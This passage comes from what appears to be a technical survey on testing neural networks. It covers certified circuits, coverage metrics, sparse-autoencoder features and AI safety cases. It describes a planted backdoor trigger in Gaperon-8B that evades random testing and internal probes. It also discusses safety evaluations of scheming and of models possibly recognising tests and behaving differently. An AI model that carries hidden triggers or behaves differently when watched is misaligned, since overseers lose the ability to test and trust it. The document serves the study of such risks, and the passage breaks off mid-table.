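Anani and colleagues address the variation between extractions. They delete each example in the dataset with a fixed probability, extract a circuit from what remains, and repeat this 1,000 times. They then calculate the share of extractions that included each component. With the default threshold τ = 0.95, they certify a component as part of the circuit if they can be confident that its true share is above 95%, and as outside the circuit if they can be confident that it is below 5%. They abstain on the remaining components and leave them out.

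Their guarantee holds for any dataset that differs by at most *r* edits, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example:

*r* = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log *p*⌋

Here *p* is the probability of deleting an example, and a short argument leads to the same formula. If someone replaces *r* examples, an extraction deletes all of them with probability *p*ʳ and then uses the same data as before. The edits can therefore change a component's share by at most 1 − *p*ʳ. A component whose share started above τ keeps a majority as long as τ − (1 − *p*ʳ) is at least 0.5.

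With the default settings for images, τ = 0.95 and *p* = 0.6, this gives *r* = 1. By this argument, a certified component keeps at least 55% of the votes after one edit, but it might fall below 95%. A larger radius requires deleting more of the examples each time. The largest radius that Anani and colleagues report, 59, requires deleting about 99% of them, so it works only with large datasets.

The certified circuits in GPT-2 small were much smaller than ordinary ones. On the task of completing a sentence with the right name, they reached the same perfect accuracy with 58% fewer edges. The method works with any extraction algorithm. It also runs on far larger networks than formal verification can handle, because it doesn't reason about all possible inputs.

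Certifying which components belong to the circuit could make step 4 of the search more reliable. If a component is certified as part of the circuit at *n* = 700 and as outside it at *n* = 701, a few unlucky examples can't explain the difference. A transfer test would still be needed to show that the difference matters.

Abstention can discard mechanisms that handle only a few inputs, which a tester looking for exceptions would want to know about. Suppose a component enters the circuit only when one unusual example is in the data. With *p* = 0.6, that example survives 40% of the time, so the component gets 40% of the votes and the method drops it. In a circuit for digital watches, many of the dropped neurons responded to hands and wrists. Dropping them helps describe how a network recognizes watches in general, but a tester may find the exceptions in the list of dropped components.

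### Following the regions of a ReLU network

Munakata and colleagues use activation regions to determine how far an image can change before a classifier relies on different pixels. They measure this with a saliency map, which shows how strongly each pixel affects the score for a class. Their title calls this "attention", but it is unrelated to attention heads. The map consists of the slopes of the network's formula, and a ReLU network has a single linear formula in each activation region. If the requirement is that the map stays the same as the image changes, one calculation per region therefore covers every image in it.

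To limit the number of regions, the team varies only two properties of an image at a time, such as its brightness and the size of a patch covering part of it. They express these changes as extra ReLU layers in front of the classifier, so the combined network has two inputs instead of one per pixel. The search starts at the unchanged image, finds neighbouring regions by switching one neuron at a time, and compares each region's map with the expected one.

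The result depends on how much change in slope the tester allows. In the two-neuron network, the slope changes from −2 to −1 at *x* = 1 and to 1 at *x* = 3. Starting at *x* = 0 with a limit of 1.5, a tester could prove that the basis stays the same up to *x* = 3. With a limit of 0.5, the proof would reach only *x* = 1. Such a limit merges activation regions into larger groups, but Munakata and colleagues say they have no clear criterion for choosing it.

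They did find a change that output testing would miss. As they darkened an image of a handwritten 8, the classifier kept labeling it an 8 even after its saliency map had collapsed and no longer followed the shape of the digit. This resembles the hidden edge at 50 kg in the shipping function. But a saliency map describes a mechanism only roughly, since it shows which pixels matter but not how the network combines them.

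Munakata and colleagues offer a full search and a faster one that follows only the outermost boundary. The faster search can overlook enclaves, which are pockets inside the boundary where the basis has changed, so only the full search can prove that the basis doesn't change anywhere in a range. The median time of both searches grew exponentially with the number of neurons, and the team concludes that the method can't yet handle a network of practical size such as VGG16, an image classifier from 2014.

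### When checking only the edge is enough

Proofs would take much less computation if a tester only had to check the edge of a set of inputs. This is sometimes possible for proofs about outputs. In *Verifying Safety of Neural Networks from Topological Perspectives*, Liang, Ren and colleagues (2023) show that checking the edge is enough to prove that every output lies in a safe set without holes, if the network is a homeomorphism on the input set. A homeomorphism is a continuous map with a continuous inverse. It can stretch and bend the input set but can't fold it, so the edge of the inputs becomes the edge of the outputs.

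The function |*x*|, which folds the number line at 0, shows why the condition matters. On the interval from −1 to 2, its value is 1 at the left end and 2 at the right end. A tester who checked only the ends might conclude that every output lies between 1 and 2, but the output at *x* = 0 is 0.

A weaker condition also works. In an open map, every point on the edge of the output set comes from the edge of the input set, though some of the input edge may land inside. A network is an open map if:

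- no layer has more neurons than the one before it,
- every weight matrix has full rank, which here means that no neuron's total is a combination of the others in its layer,
- every activation function is continuous and strictly increasing, as the sigmoid is and ReLU isn't.

In one example with two inputs, Liang and colleagues had to divide the whole input set into 10,000 cells to prove safety, but needed only 400 cells when they checked just the set's edge. If a network meets the condition on only part of the input set, the method can skip that part's interior. In another example, this left 9,071 of 40,000 cells to check. A whole transformer generally doesn't meet the condition, because its MLP blocks widen the internal state and then narrow it.

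The shortcut doesn't carry over to mechanisms. Consider

*y* = *x* + 2 × ReLU(*x* − 1) − 2 × ReLU(*x* − 2)

for inputs from 0 to 3. The output rises steadily from 0 to 5, so the function is a homeomorphism and checking the ends is enough to show that every output lies between 0 and 5. But its slope is 1 at both ends and 3 between 1 and 2. A tester who compared only the ends would miss both changes, just as halving an interval misses a middle stretch with a different mechanism.

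### Rare triggers

Proofs cover only small networks or narrow sets of inputs, so for a large language model a tester still has to rely mostly on sampling. If an input class makes up a share *p* of all inputs, the chance that *n* random tests all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To get that chance down to 5%, the tester needs

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

For a 95% chance of hitting a class that makes up one input in a hundred, a tester needs about 300 random tests, and for one in a million, about 3 million. A 99% chance takes about 4.6/*p* tests. If 3 million random tests show no sign of a class, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its share is below one in a million, provided that any test that hit the class would have revealed it.

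People can deliberately create a class far rarer than that. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun et al., 2026) studies Gaperon-8B, whose developers planted a harmless trigger in its training data. Three particular Latin words (nine tokens) make the model switch from English to French. The trigger worked 98.9% of the time.

The paper doesn't estimate how often the trigger would occur by chance, so the following is a rough calculation. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁴⁵ sequences of nine tokens. The trigger's three words also work in the other five orders, at least 96% of the time in four of them and about 70% of the time when fully reversed. So about six sequences in 10⁴⁵ set off the switch, and a tester who drew tokens at random would need around 5 × 10⁴⁴ tests. The phrase would hardly ever appear in real prompts either,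 although their tokens aren't random.

The model's outputs would do little to guide a search for the trigger. Kulumba and colleagues measured how much the model preferred French tokens to English ones. The median was +5.5 with the trigger, −0.7 without it, and −0.5 when the prompt contained all nine trigger tokens in scrambled order. Finding every token would therefore barely change this preference unless the tokens of each word were also in the right order.

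Looking inside the model doesn't necessarily help. Attention heads in the early layers combine the trigger's tokens into a signal at the last position, and the MLP in the final layer does most of the conversion of that signal into French. The team examined the layers in between with probes, simple classifiers trained to recognize French and English text from the model's internal state. In much of the second half of the network, the probes classified the state as English. Yet when the team corrupted the last position at any single layer, the switch to French failed. An internal search that relied on these probes would have missed the mechanism even on a prompt that contained the trigger.

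Patching did reveal it, but only because the team already knew the trigger phrase. There is no reason to expect a circuit extracted from ordinary prompts to include the parts that detect the trigger, and certifying that circuit against changes to the dataset wouldn't help if none of the possible examples contained the phrase.

A planted trigger is an extreme case, since its designer can choose a phrase that nobody would try. Other rare classes may be easier to reach if a tester can guess what kind of input they contain. Suppose one input in a million belongs to a class, and every input in the class is a question about drug doses. If such questions make up one input in a thousand, then one in a thousand of them belongs to the class, so 3,000 tests on drug doses are about as likely to find one as 3 million tests on inputs in general.

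## What a coverage figure measures

Random tests can miss a rare input class, so a developer needs some way to say how many classes the tests have reached. Testers express this as coverage:

coverage = units that the tests have exercised / all units on a list

Suppose a tester runs the shipping function on parcels of 10 kg and 30 kg. Coverage is 67% if the units are the three code paths, two of which were run, and 100% if the units are the two fees on the price list. The same tests on the same program can therefore give different coverage figures, depending on which units are counted. For neural networks, researchers have used neurons, pairs of neurons, decision paths and learned features as units, but nobody has shown that any of these correspond to mechanisms.

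### Neuron coverage

Pei and colleagues introduced neuron coverage with DeepXplore in 2017:

neuron coverage = neurons that at least one test switches on / all neurons

The small network that reached the value 8 in two ways has six hidden neurons. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, calculate their values on the same two inputs:

| Input | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | Neurons on |
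|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1, 0, 1 | 3, 0, 8 | 4 of 6 |
| (0, −1) | 0, 2, 0 | 0, 12, 8 | 3 of 6 |

Every neuron is on for at least one of the two inputs, so these two tests give 100% neuron coverage. But the network has 12 activation regions, and the tests reach only two of them. Further tests could still find errors but couldn't raise the coverage.

Neuron coverage also saturates in larger networks. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) reports that standard test sets reached 100% neuron coverage on two of five image networks. A tester can make the criterion stricter by counting a neuron only if its value exceeds a higher threshold, but nothing about the network determines which threshold is right. In LeNet-1, a small digit classifier, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.75 reduced coverage from 100% to 24%.

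Low coverage is also hard to interpret. In a network that tracks the centre line of an airport runway, the test images switched on only 68% of the neurons. The others may respond to runway images missing from the test set, or there may be no runway image that switches them on. In the second case, they shouldn't be in the denominator.

### Value ranges, extreme values and pairs of neurons

Later criteria use finer units. One divides the range between each neuron's lowest and highest values on the training data into *k* equal sections. Each section is a unit, so the denominator is *k* times the number of neurons. Another criterion counts values above or below that range. Full coverage would then require tests that push every neuron outside its training range, which may be impossible with realistic inputs.

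Both criteria measure one neuron at a time, so they can miss a change in how the network computed a value. In the small network, the last neuron's two 8s fall in the same section, even though different neurons produced them.

Sun and colleagues adapted a criterion that considers how neurons affect each other. MC/DC (modified condition/decision coverage) is the strict form of coverage that the avionics standard requires. For the decision "(*A* or *B*) and *C*", four tests are enough:

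| Test | *A* | *B* | *C* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | true | false | false |
| 2 | true | false | true | true |
| 3 | false | false | true | false |
| 4 | false | true | true | true |

Tests 2 and 3 differ only in *A*, and the result changes. Tests 3 and 4 show the same for *B*, and tests 1 and 4 for *C*.

In the network version, each neuron is a decision, and the neurons in the layer before it are its conditions. Coverage counts pairs of neurons in adjacent layers. Two tests cover a pair if the earlier neuron switches on or off between the tests, no other neuron in its layer switches, and the later neuron switches too.

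The small network has 3 × 3 = 9 such pairs between its hidden layers. The tests (0, 1) and (0, −1) cover none of them, because all three neurons in the first hidden layer switch at once. A third test, (3, −1), gives 11, 2 and 0 in the first hidden layer and 8, 45 and 0 in the second. Between (0, −1) and (3, −1), only one neuron switches in the first hidden layer and two switch in the second, so the three tests cover 2 of the 9 pairs, or 22%.

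This criterion is much harder to saturate, but a covered pair doesn't always show that one neuron affects the other. The other neurons in the earlier layer may stay on while their values change, and those changes could switch the later neuron instead. The number of pairs also grows quickly, reaching 16 million for two layers of 4,000 neurons.

Sun and colleagues generated tests for ten small digit classifiers and covered 87 to 100% of the pairs. Between 6 and 19% of the test pairs were adversarial examples, in which a small change to the image changed the label. The search can therefore find errors, but these results don't show that a network with 100% coverage has few errors left.

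Usman and colleagues' results for LeNet-1 show how much the choice of unit matters. All of these figures come from the same network and the same 10,000 test images:

| Unit | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Neurons with a value above 0 | 100% |
| Neurons with a value above 0.75 | 24% |
| Value sections, 10 per neuron | 95% |
| Value sections, 1,000 per neuron | 60% |
| Extreme values | 0.9% |
| MC/DC pairs, switching on or off | 5.8% |
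| MC/DC pairs, changing in value | 100% |

The MC/DC rows use groups of neurons instead of single neurons to keep the calculation manageable. A developer could truthfully report almost any level of coverage for this network by choosing which unit to count.

### Neuron path coverage

Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *NPC*, proposed a criterion that comes closer to counting mechanisms. They were responding to several studies that had found little or no relation between the earlier criteria and a test set's ability to reveal errors. Their method, neuron path coverage, groups images by the neurons that contributed most to the classifier's decision:

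1. Start from the score of the predicted class and trace it back through the network, dividing it among the neurons in each layer according to their contributions.
2. In each layer, keep the largest contributors until they account for a set share of the score. These neurons form the image's decision path.
3. For each class, sort the paths of the training images into *k* groups and merge each group into one typical path.
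4. Compare a test image's path with every typical path for its predicted class. In each layer, record the overlap in one of *m* equal ranges between 0 and 1.

The coverage is then

ranges reached / (classes × *k* × layers × *m*)

With ten classes, four groups per class, five layers and 200 ranges, the denominator is 40,000. Only 40 typical paths are being tested, but the denominator counts 200 ranges of overlap with each path in each of the five layers. One test reaches at most 4 × 5 = 20 units, so full coverage takes at least 2,000 tests. It also requires tests that overlap with each typical path to every degree, from almost nothing to a perfect match. A count out of 40 would better show whether the tests have exercised all the paths.

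Xie and colleagues have good evidence that the paths matter to the decision. The neurons on an image's path made up 13 to 41% of each layer on average, depending on the network. Setting them all to zero changed the predicted class for 96 to 100% of training images, while setting all the other neurons to zero changed it for at most 12.5%.

The evidence that different groups use different mechanisms is weaker. In a digit classifier, paths in the same group had an average overlap of 0.71. Paths in different groups for the same digit overlapped by 0.38, about as little as paths for different digits (0.39). One group of fours contained fours that look like nines. But the grouping algorithm searches for such differences between paths, so it would find some even if the network used one mechanism for all fours. As with prompts grouped by attribution scores, a transfer test is needed to show whether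 the differences matter, and Xie and colleagues didn't run one.

The number of groups, *k*, is also a setting. It was chosen for each network after several values were tried, partly by how much the merged paths affected predictions. Going from four groups to seven would raise the denominator in the example from 40,000 to 70,000 without any change to the network.

Neuron path coverage tracked the variety of a test set's predicted classes better than other criteria did. For sets of 100 images, the correlation averaged about 0.6, compared with at most 0.3 for the others. Part of this correlation follows from the definition, because a test set whose images all get the same label can cover only one tenth of the units in a ten-class network.

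### Coverage in language models

Most of this research used image classifiers. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) studied seven coverage criteria on language models, including BERT, T5 and Llama 2. The largest had 7 billion parameters, and all of them are small or old by current standards. The criteria included neuron coverage, value ranges, extreme values and two newer ones based on statistical relations between neurons. The study left out MC/DC because it requires too much computation. Neuron path coverage, the criterion closest to mechanisms, also remains untested on these models. The study excluded it because tracing contributions is often impractical and works only for classifiers.

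The first experiment tested whether coverage responds to errors. Ren and colleagues started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made small changes to them, such as misspelling a word. To the original texts they added either 5,000 altered texts that the model still classified correctly or 5,000 that it now got wrong. Either addition raised coverage by almost 5 percentage points on average. The paper reports as its main finding that the texts that caused errors raised coverage by only 0.32 points more, though another passage gives 0.28 and the differences in the results table average about 0.23. With any of these figures, the conclusion is that coverage rose because the texts were new, and whether the model got them wrong made almost no difference.

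This is a serious problem for anyone who uses coverage as a sign that tests will find errors. It is less of a problem for measuring coverage of mechanisms, because a misspelled word may cause an error without changing the mechanism, and a good measure of mechanism coverage shouldn't rise when that happens.

The second experiment tested whether more diverse sets of texts have higher coverage. On classification tasks, Ren and colleagues first compared 5,000 different texts with two sets made of many slight variations on a small sample. Coverage put the three sets in the expected order in 26 of 33 combinations of model and criterion. They then compared sets with texts from one class and from two classes, and the order was as expected in 30 of 33 combinations. Some of the failures occurred because coverage was already at or near 100%. In translation and summarization, where they tested only the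 first kind of diversity, the order was as expected in 18 of 22 combinations.

These are easy comparisons, and a tester could check class balance by counting labels. The results support using coverage to detect a repetitive test set, but they don't show that a diverse set has reached every mechanism.

The third experiment used coverage to guide a search for errors. A program generated 10,000 altered versions from 1,000 starting texts, and the guided searches kept altering the versions that raised coverage.

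| Search | Texts that changed the model's answer, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Random changes | 1,589 |
| Guided by neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Guided by high extreme values | 1,801 |
| Guided by high and low extreme values | 1,815 |
| Guided by all three | 2,045 |

The gain is 4.56% in the abstract but 3.35% in the introduction. The table supports the first figure, since 20.45% minus 15.89% is 4.56 percentage points, while 3.35 doesn't match any reported result. The combined search found 29% more errors than random changes, which would need about 12,900 texts to find as many. Guidance is therefore worthwhile only if calculating coverage, which took about 265 seconds here, takes less time than running another 2,900 texts.

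Two choices in the study could cause it to miss mechanisms. Ren and colleagues averaged each neuron's value over all the tokens in a text, so a neuron that responds strongly to a single token may still have a small average. They also excluded the queries, keys and values inside attention heads, which determine how information moves between positions, but they suggest including them in future criteria.

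### Learned features as units

A single neuron often responds to unrelated things, so researchers have looked for units with clearer meanings. One method is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to describe a model's internal state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

*h* ≈ *b* + *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ

Here *h* is the internal state, *b* is a constant, and *d*₁ to *d*ₘ are the directions, called features. The autoencoder sets most of the numbers *z* to zero, and a feature is active if its number is above zero.

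Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides such dictionaries for every layer of seven Qwen models. For Qwen3-8B, each layer's dictionary has about 65,000 features, and at most 50 or 100 are active at a time. One feature in a Qwen3 model responds to Chinese text. When the model mixed Chinese into an English answer, suppressing this feature kept the answer in English.

Qwen Team uses these features to measure how repetitive a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) is. It records the features that are active at the last token of each question, then calculates

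*c*ₙ = features that *n* random questions activate / features that the whole benchmark activates

averaged over many random choices of questions. The redundancy score is the sum of *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on up to the full benchmark, divided by the number of features that the whole benchmark activates. Here are two invented benchmarks with three questions each:

| Active features in each question | *c*₁, *c*₂, *c*₃ | Redundancy |
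|---|---|---|
| {1, 2}, {1, 2}, {1, 3} | 0.67, 0.89, 1 | 2.56 / 3 = 0.85 |
| {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6} | 0.33, 0.67, 1 | 2 / 6 = 0.33 |

To check this score, Qwen Team tested 26 versions of its models on 17 benchmarks and measured how well small random samples of questions reproduced each benchmark's ranking of the models. The two measures of redundancy had a rank correlation of about 0.85. A developer could therefore estimate which benchmarks can be shortened by using the features instead of running many models.

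The same method can compare two benchmarks. MATH, a set of competition problems, activates 63% of the features that the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K activates, while GSM8K activates only 10% of MATH's. Qwen Team concludes that developers who use MATH can safely drop GSM8K. That would leave 37% of GSM8K's features untested, which may be reasonable for ranking models, but a tester looking for rare failures would want to examine those features first.

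The denominator also makes the coverage figure a poor measure of what a benchmark misses. Because *c*ₙ counts only features that the benchmark activates, the full benchmark always scores 100%. Using the whole dictionary as the denominator would avoid this, but only if the dictionary contains the features the model uses.

### Do the features beat random ones?

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested this on artificial internal states built from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare. They trained four types of sparse autoencoder on these states. Three types recovered only 7 to 9% of the features. The fourth, Top-k, which Qwen-Scope also uses, recovered 43%. When all the features were equally common, Top-k recovered 99.9%, so it seems to have trouble mainly with rare features. A tester is most likely to overlook these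 features, and the denominator leaves out any that are missing from the dictionary.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders on real language models and compared them with versions whose directions had to stay close to random starting points. The restricted versions did almost as well on standard tests:

| Test | Fully trained | Kept near random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the internal state | 0.85 | 0.79 |
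| Matching features to verbal descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Each "near random" direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. It could still reach a similarity of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that starting point, so the restricted versions could learn a good deal. Versions with fixed random directions mostly did worse, scoring about 0.6 on reconstruction and on changing facts. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the standard tests and don't conclude that sparse autoencoders are useless.

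Qwen Team's benchmark analysis doesn't compare its features with random ones. Random directions might also detect when two questions produce similar internal states, and so give a similar redundancy score. In that case the score would still help developers shorten benchmarks, but they couldn't treat each feature as a separate capability. Recalculating the 0.85 correlation using random dictionaries would show whether random directions work as well.

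Even a perfect dictionary would list only what a model represents, not how it computes its answer. Two prompts can activate the same features at one layer through different computations, and one algorithm can process many different features.

### What coverage of mechanisms would need

To report meaningfully what share of mechanisms a test covers, a tester would need a finite list of mechanisms, a rule that assigns each new input to an entry on the list, and an estimate of what the list leaves out.

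| Unit | Finite list | Rule for new inputs | Estimate of what is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, value ranges and pairs | Yes, but the units aren't mechanisms | Yes | Unexercised units are known, but some may be unreachable |
| Activation regions | Only for small ReLU networks | Yes | Only where the list is complete |
| Decision paths | Yes, with a chosen number of groups | Yes, by overlap | No, though low overlap may reveal an unfamiliar path |
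| Sparse autoencoder features | Yes, but the units aren't mechanisms | Yes | No, because features may be missing from the dictionary |
| Candidate algorithms | Only those that someone has proposed | For some narrow tasks | Unexplained inputs can be counted, but not the mechanisms behind them |

No method has all three for the mechanisms of a large language model. If a reliable rule for assigning inputs existed, statistics could supply part of the estimate. In a random sample, the chance that the next input belongs to a class not yet seen is roughly

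classes seen exactly once / inputs tested

If 12 of 1,000 random prompts are each the only one in their class, the Good–Turing estimate is that about 1.2% of future prompts of the same kind will belong to unseen classes. The estimate doesn't give the number of unseen classes, since those prompts could all use a single mechanism or hundreds of different ones.

The estimate also depends on choosing the right classes. If each activation pattern were a class, almost every prompt would be the only member of its class, and the formula would give nearly 100% however many prompts the tester tried. With very broad classes it would soon give 0%, even if some classes contained several mechanisms. The closest thing to a suitable rule for sorting prompts into classes is the classifier Li and colleagues trained to recognize which list questions Gemma-2-2B answers by position. It covers one algorithm on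 one task, and it doesn't identify the mechanisms behind the remaining questions.

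## The coverage claim in a safety case, premise by premise

In a safety case, a coverage figure supports a larger claim, such as "this model is safe to use inside the company". A map of mechanism boundaries would be used the same way. Several premises connect "the tests covered every class on the map" to "the model is safe", and the developer needs all of them to be true.

### What developers and reviewers say about completeness

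The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested whether recent Claude models, including Mythos Preview, would undermine safety research. It wrote that its results don't establish that models will never do so in real use, because the models might have recognised the test and behaved differently, and because the institute could "only test a limited number of scenarios". Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) name the same two limitations in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*.

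Google DeepMind published a more ambitious argument about its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The top-level claim is that the model is unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. DeepMind argues that a model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm. It uses test results to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

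Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week on this case for three months. Their report, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, April 2026), distinguishes a narrow claim from a broad one. The test results moderately support the narrow claim, that the model doesn't reliably show these abilities on the tasks DeepMind designed. They only weakly support the broad claim, that the model lacks the abilities that would matter in deployment.

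The reviewers also question whether severe harm requires stealth at all. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without anyone hiding anything. The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had published it only as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for deployment decisions.

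One of their criticisms, which bears directly on mechanism maps, is that the tests measure behaviour on particular tasks, while the claim is that the model lacks a dangerous ability. They believe black-box behavioural tests alone cannot provide the assurance that such a critical decision needs. A mechanism map would add evidence from inside the model, so it might help with the step from "on these tasks" to "in deployment".

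*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticizes AI safety cases more broadly for typically presenting a system as safe because its developer couldn't find anything wrong with it at deployment. In aerospace, tests are only one step in the safety argument, which also relies on engineering decisions made throughout development to reduce the chance of harm.

### How Assurance 2.0 handles doubt

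The reviewers of DeepMind's case used Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby for building and challenging safety cases. A case consists of claims, evidence and the arguments connecting them. A defeater is a reason to doubt any of these. The method includes three ways to examine a case.

The positive view is an assessment of whether the argument works. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) requires each piece of evidence to pass a threshold of credibility and each reasoning step to be deductive, so that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. "The model passed every test, so it is safe" is not deductive. The developer has to add a premise, such as "the tests represent real use", and a reviewer can then ask for evidence of it.

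The negative view is a search for defeaters. Reviewers may write whole counter-cases to argue that the evidence doesn't justify deployment. The developer can respond to a defeater by refuting it or by changing the system or the case.

The residual view covers the remaining doubts. According to *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), the developer must accept them for the case to be complete. For a doubt to count as accepted, the reviewers of DeepMind's case expect someone to have assessed the risk it poses and told the people who make the decision. DeepMind had listed defeaters to its own argument and still expected the case to hold in the near future, but it did not estimate the remaining risks or explain why they were acceptable.

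Attempts to express the remaining doubt as one number have not worked well. One method reports how many of the known defeaters the developer has resolved, for example 8 out of 10. This has the same weakness as a coverage figure, because the total includes only the doubts someone thought of. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) quotes Bloomfield and Rushby's view that confidence can't be reduced to a single measurement.

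Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to calculate confidence in a small part of a safety case about cyberattacks. That part had seven components, all of which had to hold, so 95% confidence overall required 99.3% confidence in each. Multiplying the confidences gives 0.993⁷ ≈ 95% if the components are independent. Adding up the doubts gives nearly the same answer without that assumption (7 × 0.7% = 4.9%). Barrett and colleagues expect such high confidence to be very hard to achieve, though several different arguments for the same claim might make it easier.

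### The argument a mechanism map would support

Suppose a pharmacy runs a chat assistant, and its developer has a mechanism map that sorts customers' questions into three classes. This is more than current methods can deliver, but it lets us see what the map would be worth. The classes are questions about orders and opening hours (90% of all questions), about prescriptions (9.9%) and about overdoses (0.1%). A failure is an answer that could harm someone. The developer argues:

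1. The classes exhaust the operating domain, the range of inputs and conditions for which the developer claims that the system is safe.
2. Within a class, the model is alike in the respect that matters for safety.
3. The developer has tested each class and each edge enough.
4. The inputs in deployment fall in the tested classes.
5. The map still holds after the model is updated.

The conclusion is that the rate of harmful answers in use stays below a stated limit. If we use the calculation from Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 95% confidence in the conclusion requires about 99% confidence in each premise. With 90% confidence in each premise, confidence in the conclusion is 59% if the doubts are independent, and it could be as low as 50% if they aren't.

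### The classes exhaust the operating domain

A developer can make this premise true by definition. In the shipping function, the three weight ranges cover every parcel. For the pharmacy assistant, the developer can add a fourth class called "everything else" so that every possible question has a class.

But the questions in "everything else" are grouped together only because nobody has classified them, so testing one gives little evidence about another. New questions also keep joining the group. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that traditional safety cases assume a complete analysis of hazards, which is reasonable when engineers build a system to a specification. But developers of AI models discover many capabilities only after training.

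Sometimes the operating domain is unclear. DeepMind's case applies to "internal deployment", and the external reviewers couldn't tell whether that meant a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They also couldn't tell whether "the model" included the tools, long-term memory and surrounding software that employees would use with it. These details affect which inputs the model can receive. For example, if the pharmacy assistant can read web pages, it can receive text from anyone who publishes one.

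The developer can partly address this by keeping the domain narrow and enforcing its limits. A filter could send any question outside the three classes to a pharmacist instead of the model. The premise then depends on how reliably the filter recognises such questions. A cautious developer would assume that the model fails on every one the filter misses. If these make up 1% of the questions the model answers, the developer can't claim a failure rate below 1%, however well the model does on other tests.

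### Members of a class are alike

The case for this premise is that a shared mechanism gives a reason to expect untested inputs to behave like tested ones. If one circuit explains the model's answers on a random sample of prescription questions and passes the transfer test between subgroups, the developer has more evidence for this than the questions' apparent similarity. But inputs that share a mechanism can still have different outcomes, just as a line of code that divides by `kg - 30` fails only at 30 kg.

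Cheng and Yan (2021), in *Testing Autonomous Systems with Believed Equivalence Refinement*, propose a way to work with classes that may turn out to be wrong. The tester chooses some categories, such as time of day (day or night) and whether there is a vehicle in front. Inputs with the same value in every category form a class. The tester also chooses an evaluation function, which might return "correct" or "wrong" for each result. The classes show believed equivalence if

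same value in every category → same evaluation

for every pair of inputs tested so far. The definition says nothing about untested inputs, so a single new test can end the belief.

Suppose a network that detects vehicles has passed every daytime test with a vehicle in front, and then misses a white truck in heavy snow. If the network is at fault, the developer can correct it until it passes the new test too. If the developer instead accepts that the class "daytime, vehicle in front" was too coarse, they can refine it in two ways. A cut splits an existing value, for example by separating white vehicles from others. An expansion adds a new category, such as snow or no snow.

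Either refinement can invalidate an earlier claim of 100% coverage. After a cut, for example, the tests may include white vehicles by day but none at night. To limit the number of new tests, Cheng and Yan require the tests to cover every combination of values for any two or three categories, not for all categories at once. With 50 categories of two values each, covering every combination of all 50 would take 2⁵⁰ tests.

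The method was applied to a small network that steers a car to keep it in its lane. The network takes six numbers, and the evaluation function sorts its output into five steering categories, from strong left to strong right. Each input started with a single interval, so there was only one input class. Whenever two tests in the same input class gave different steering, a program split an interval.

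| Tests so far | Intervals for the six inputs | Possible classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 28, 14, 13, 5, 2, 1 | 50,960 |
| 40,000 | 39, 21, 18, 13, 12, 3 | 6.9 million |
| 80,000 | 41, 22, 18, 15, 16, 3 | 11.7 million |

The number of intervals almost stopped growing. Cheng and Yan say this is because most new tests agreed with earlier ones. But 80,000 tests can reach at most 0.7% of 11.7 million classes, so nearly all the classes were empty. The classes also depended on the order in which the program considered the inputs. When it started from the last input instead of the first, the intervals after 1,000 tests were 1, 3, 9, 12, 16 and 3.

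Many of these cuts are probably behaviour boundaries, marking places where the correct steering changes. A tester who wants classes based on mechanism needs a different evaluation function, such as one that returns the algorithm behind the model's answer. Cheng and Yan's definition allows such a function. For a safety case, the function should return whatever matters for safety, which for the pharmacy assistant is whether the answer could cause harm.

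A developer could also abuse refinement by giving every failure a class of its own, which would leave the other classes with no recorded failures. This is possible because an expansion always restores agreement, since the new category separates the new test from all the old ones. Cheng and Yan try to avoid single-point classes by requiring a minimum distance between a cut and the tests around it, and by checking that inputs close to the new test get the same evaluation.

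The premise doesn't have to be exactly true to be useful. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues accept simplifications in a safety case if the developer can show that they are "true enough" for the decision (*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, 2026). If the assistant processed brand and generic names by different mechanisms, the developer could still put them in one class after showing that the difference doesn't affect the safety of the answers. But if a customer then received a harmful answer about a child's dose while the answers about adult doses were safe, treating "prescriptions" as one class would no longer be true enough.

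### Each class and edge has had enough tests

The number of tests needed depends partly on whether dividing them among classes helps. Suppose 1% of all inputs cause a failure, and the inputs fall into two classes, one with 90% of them and one with 10%. The table gives the chance that ten tests find at least one failure.

| Location of the failing inputs | Ten random tests | Nine in the large class, one in the small | Five in each class |
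|---|---|---|---|
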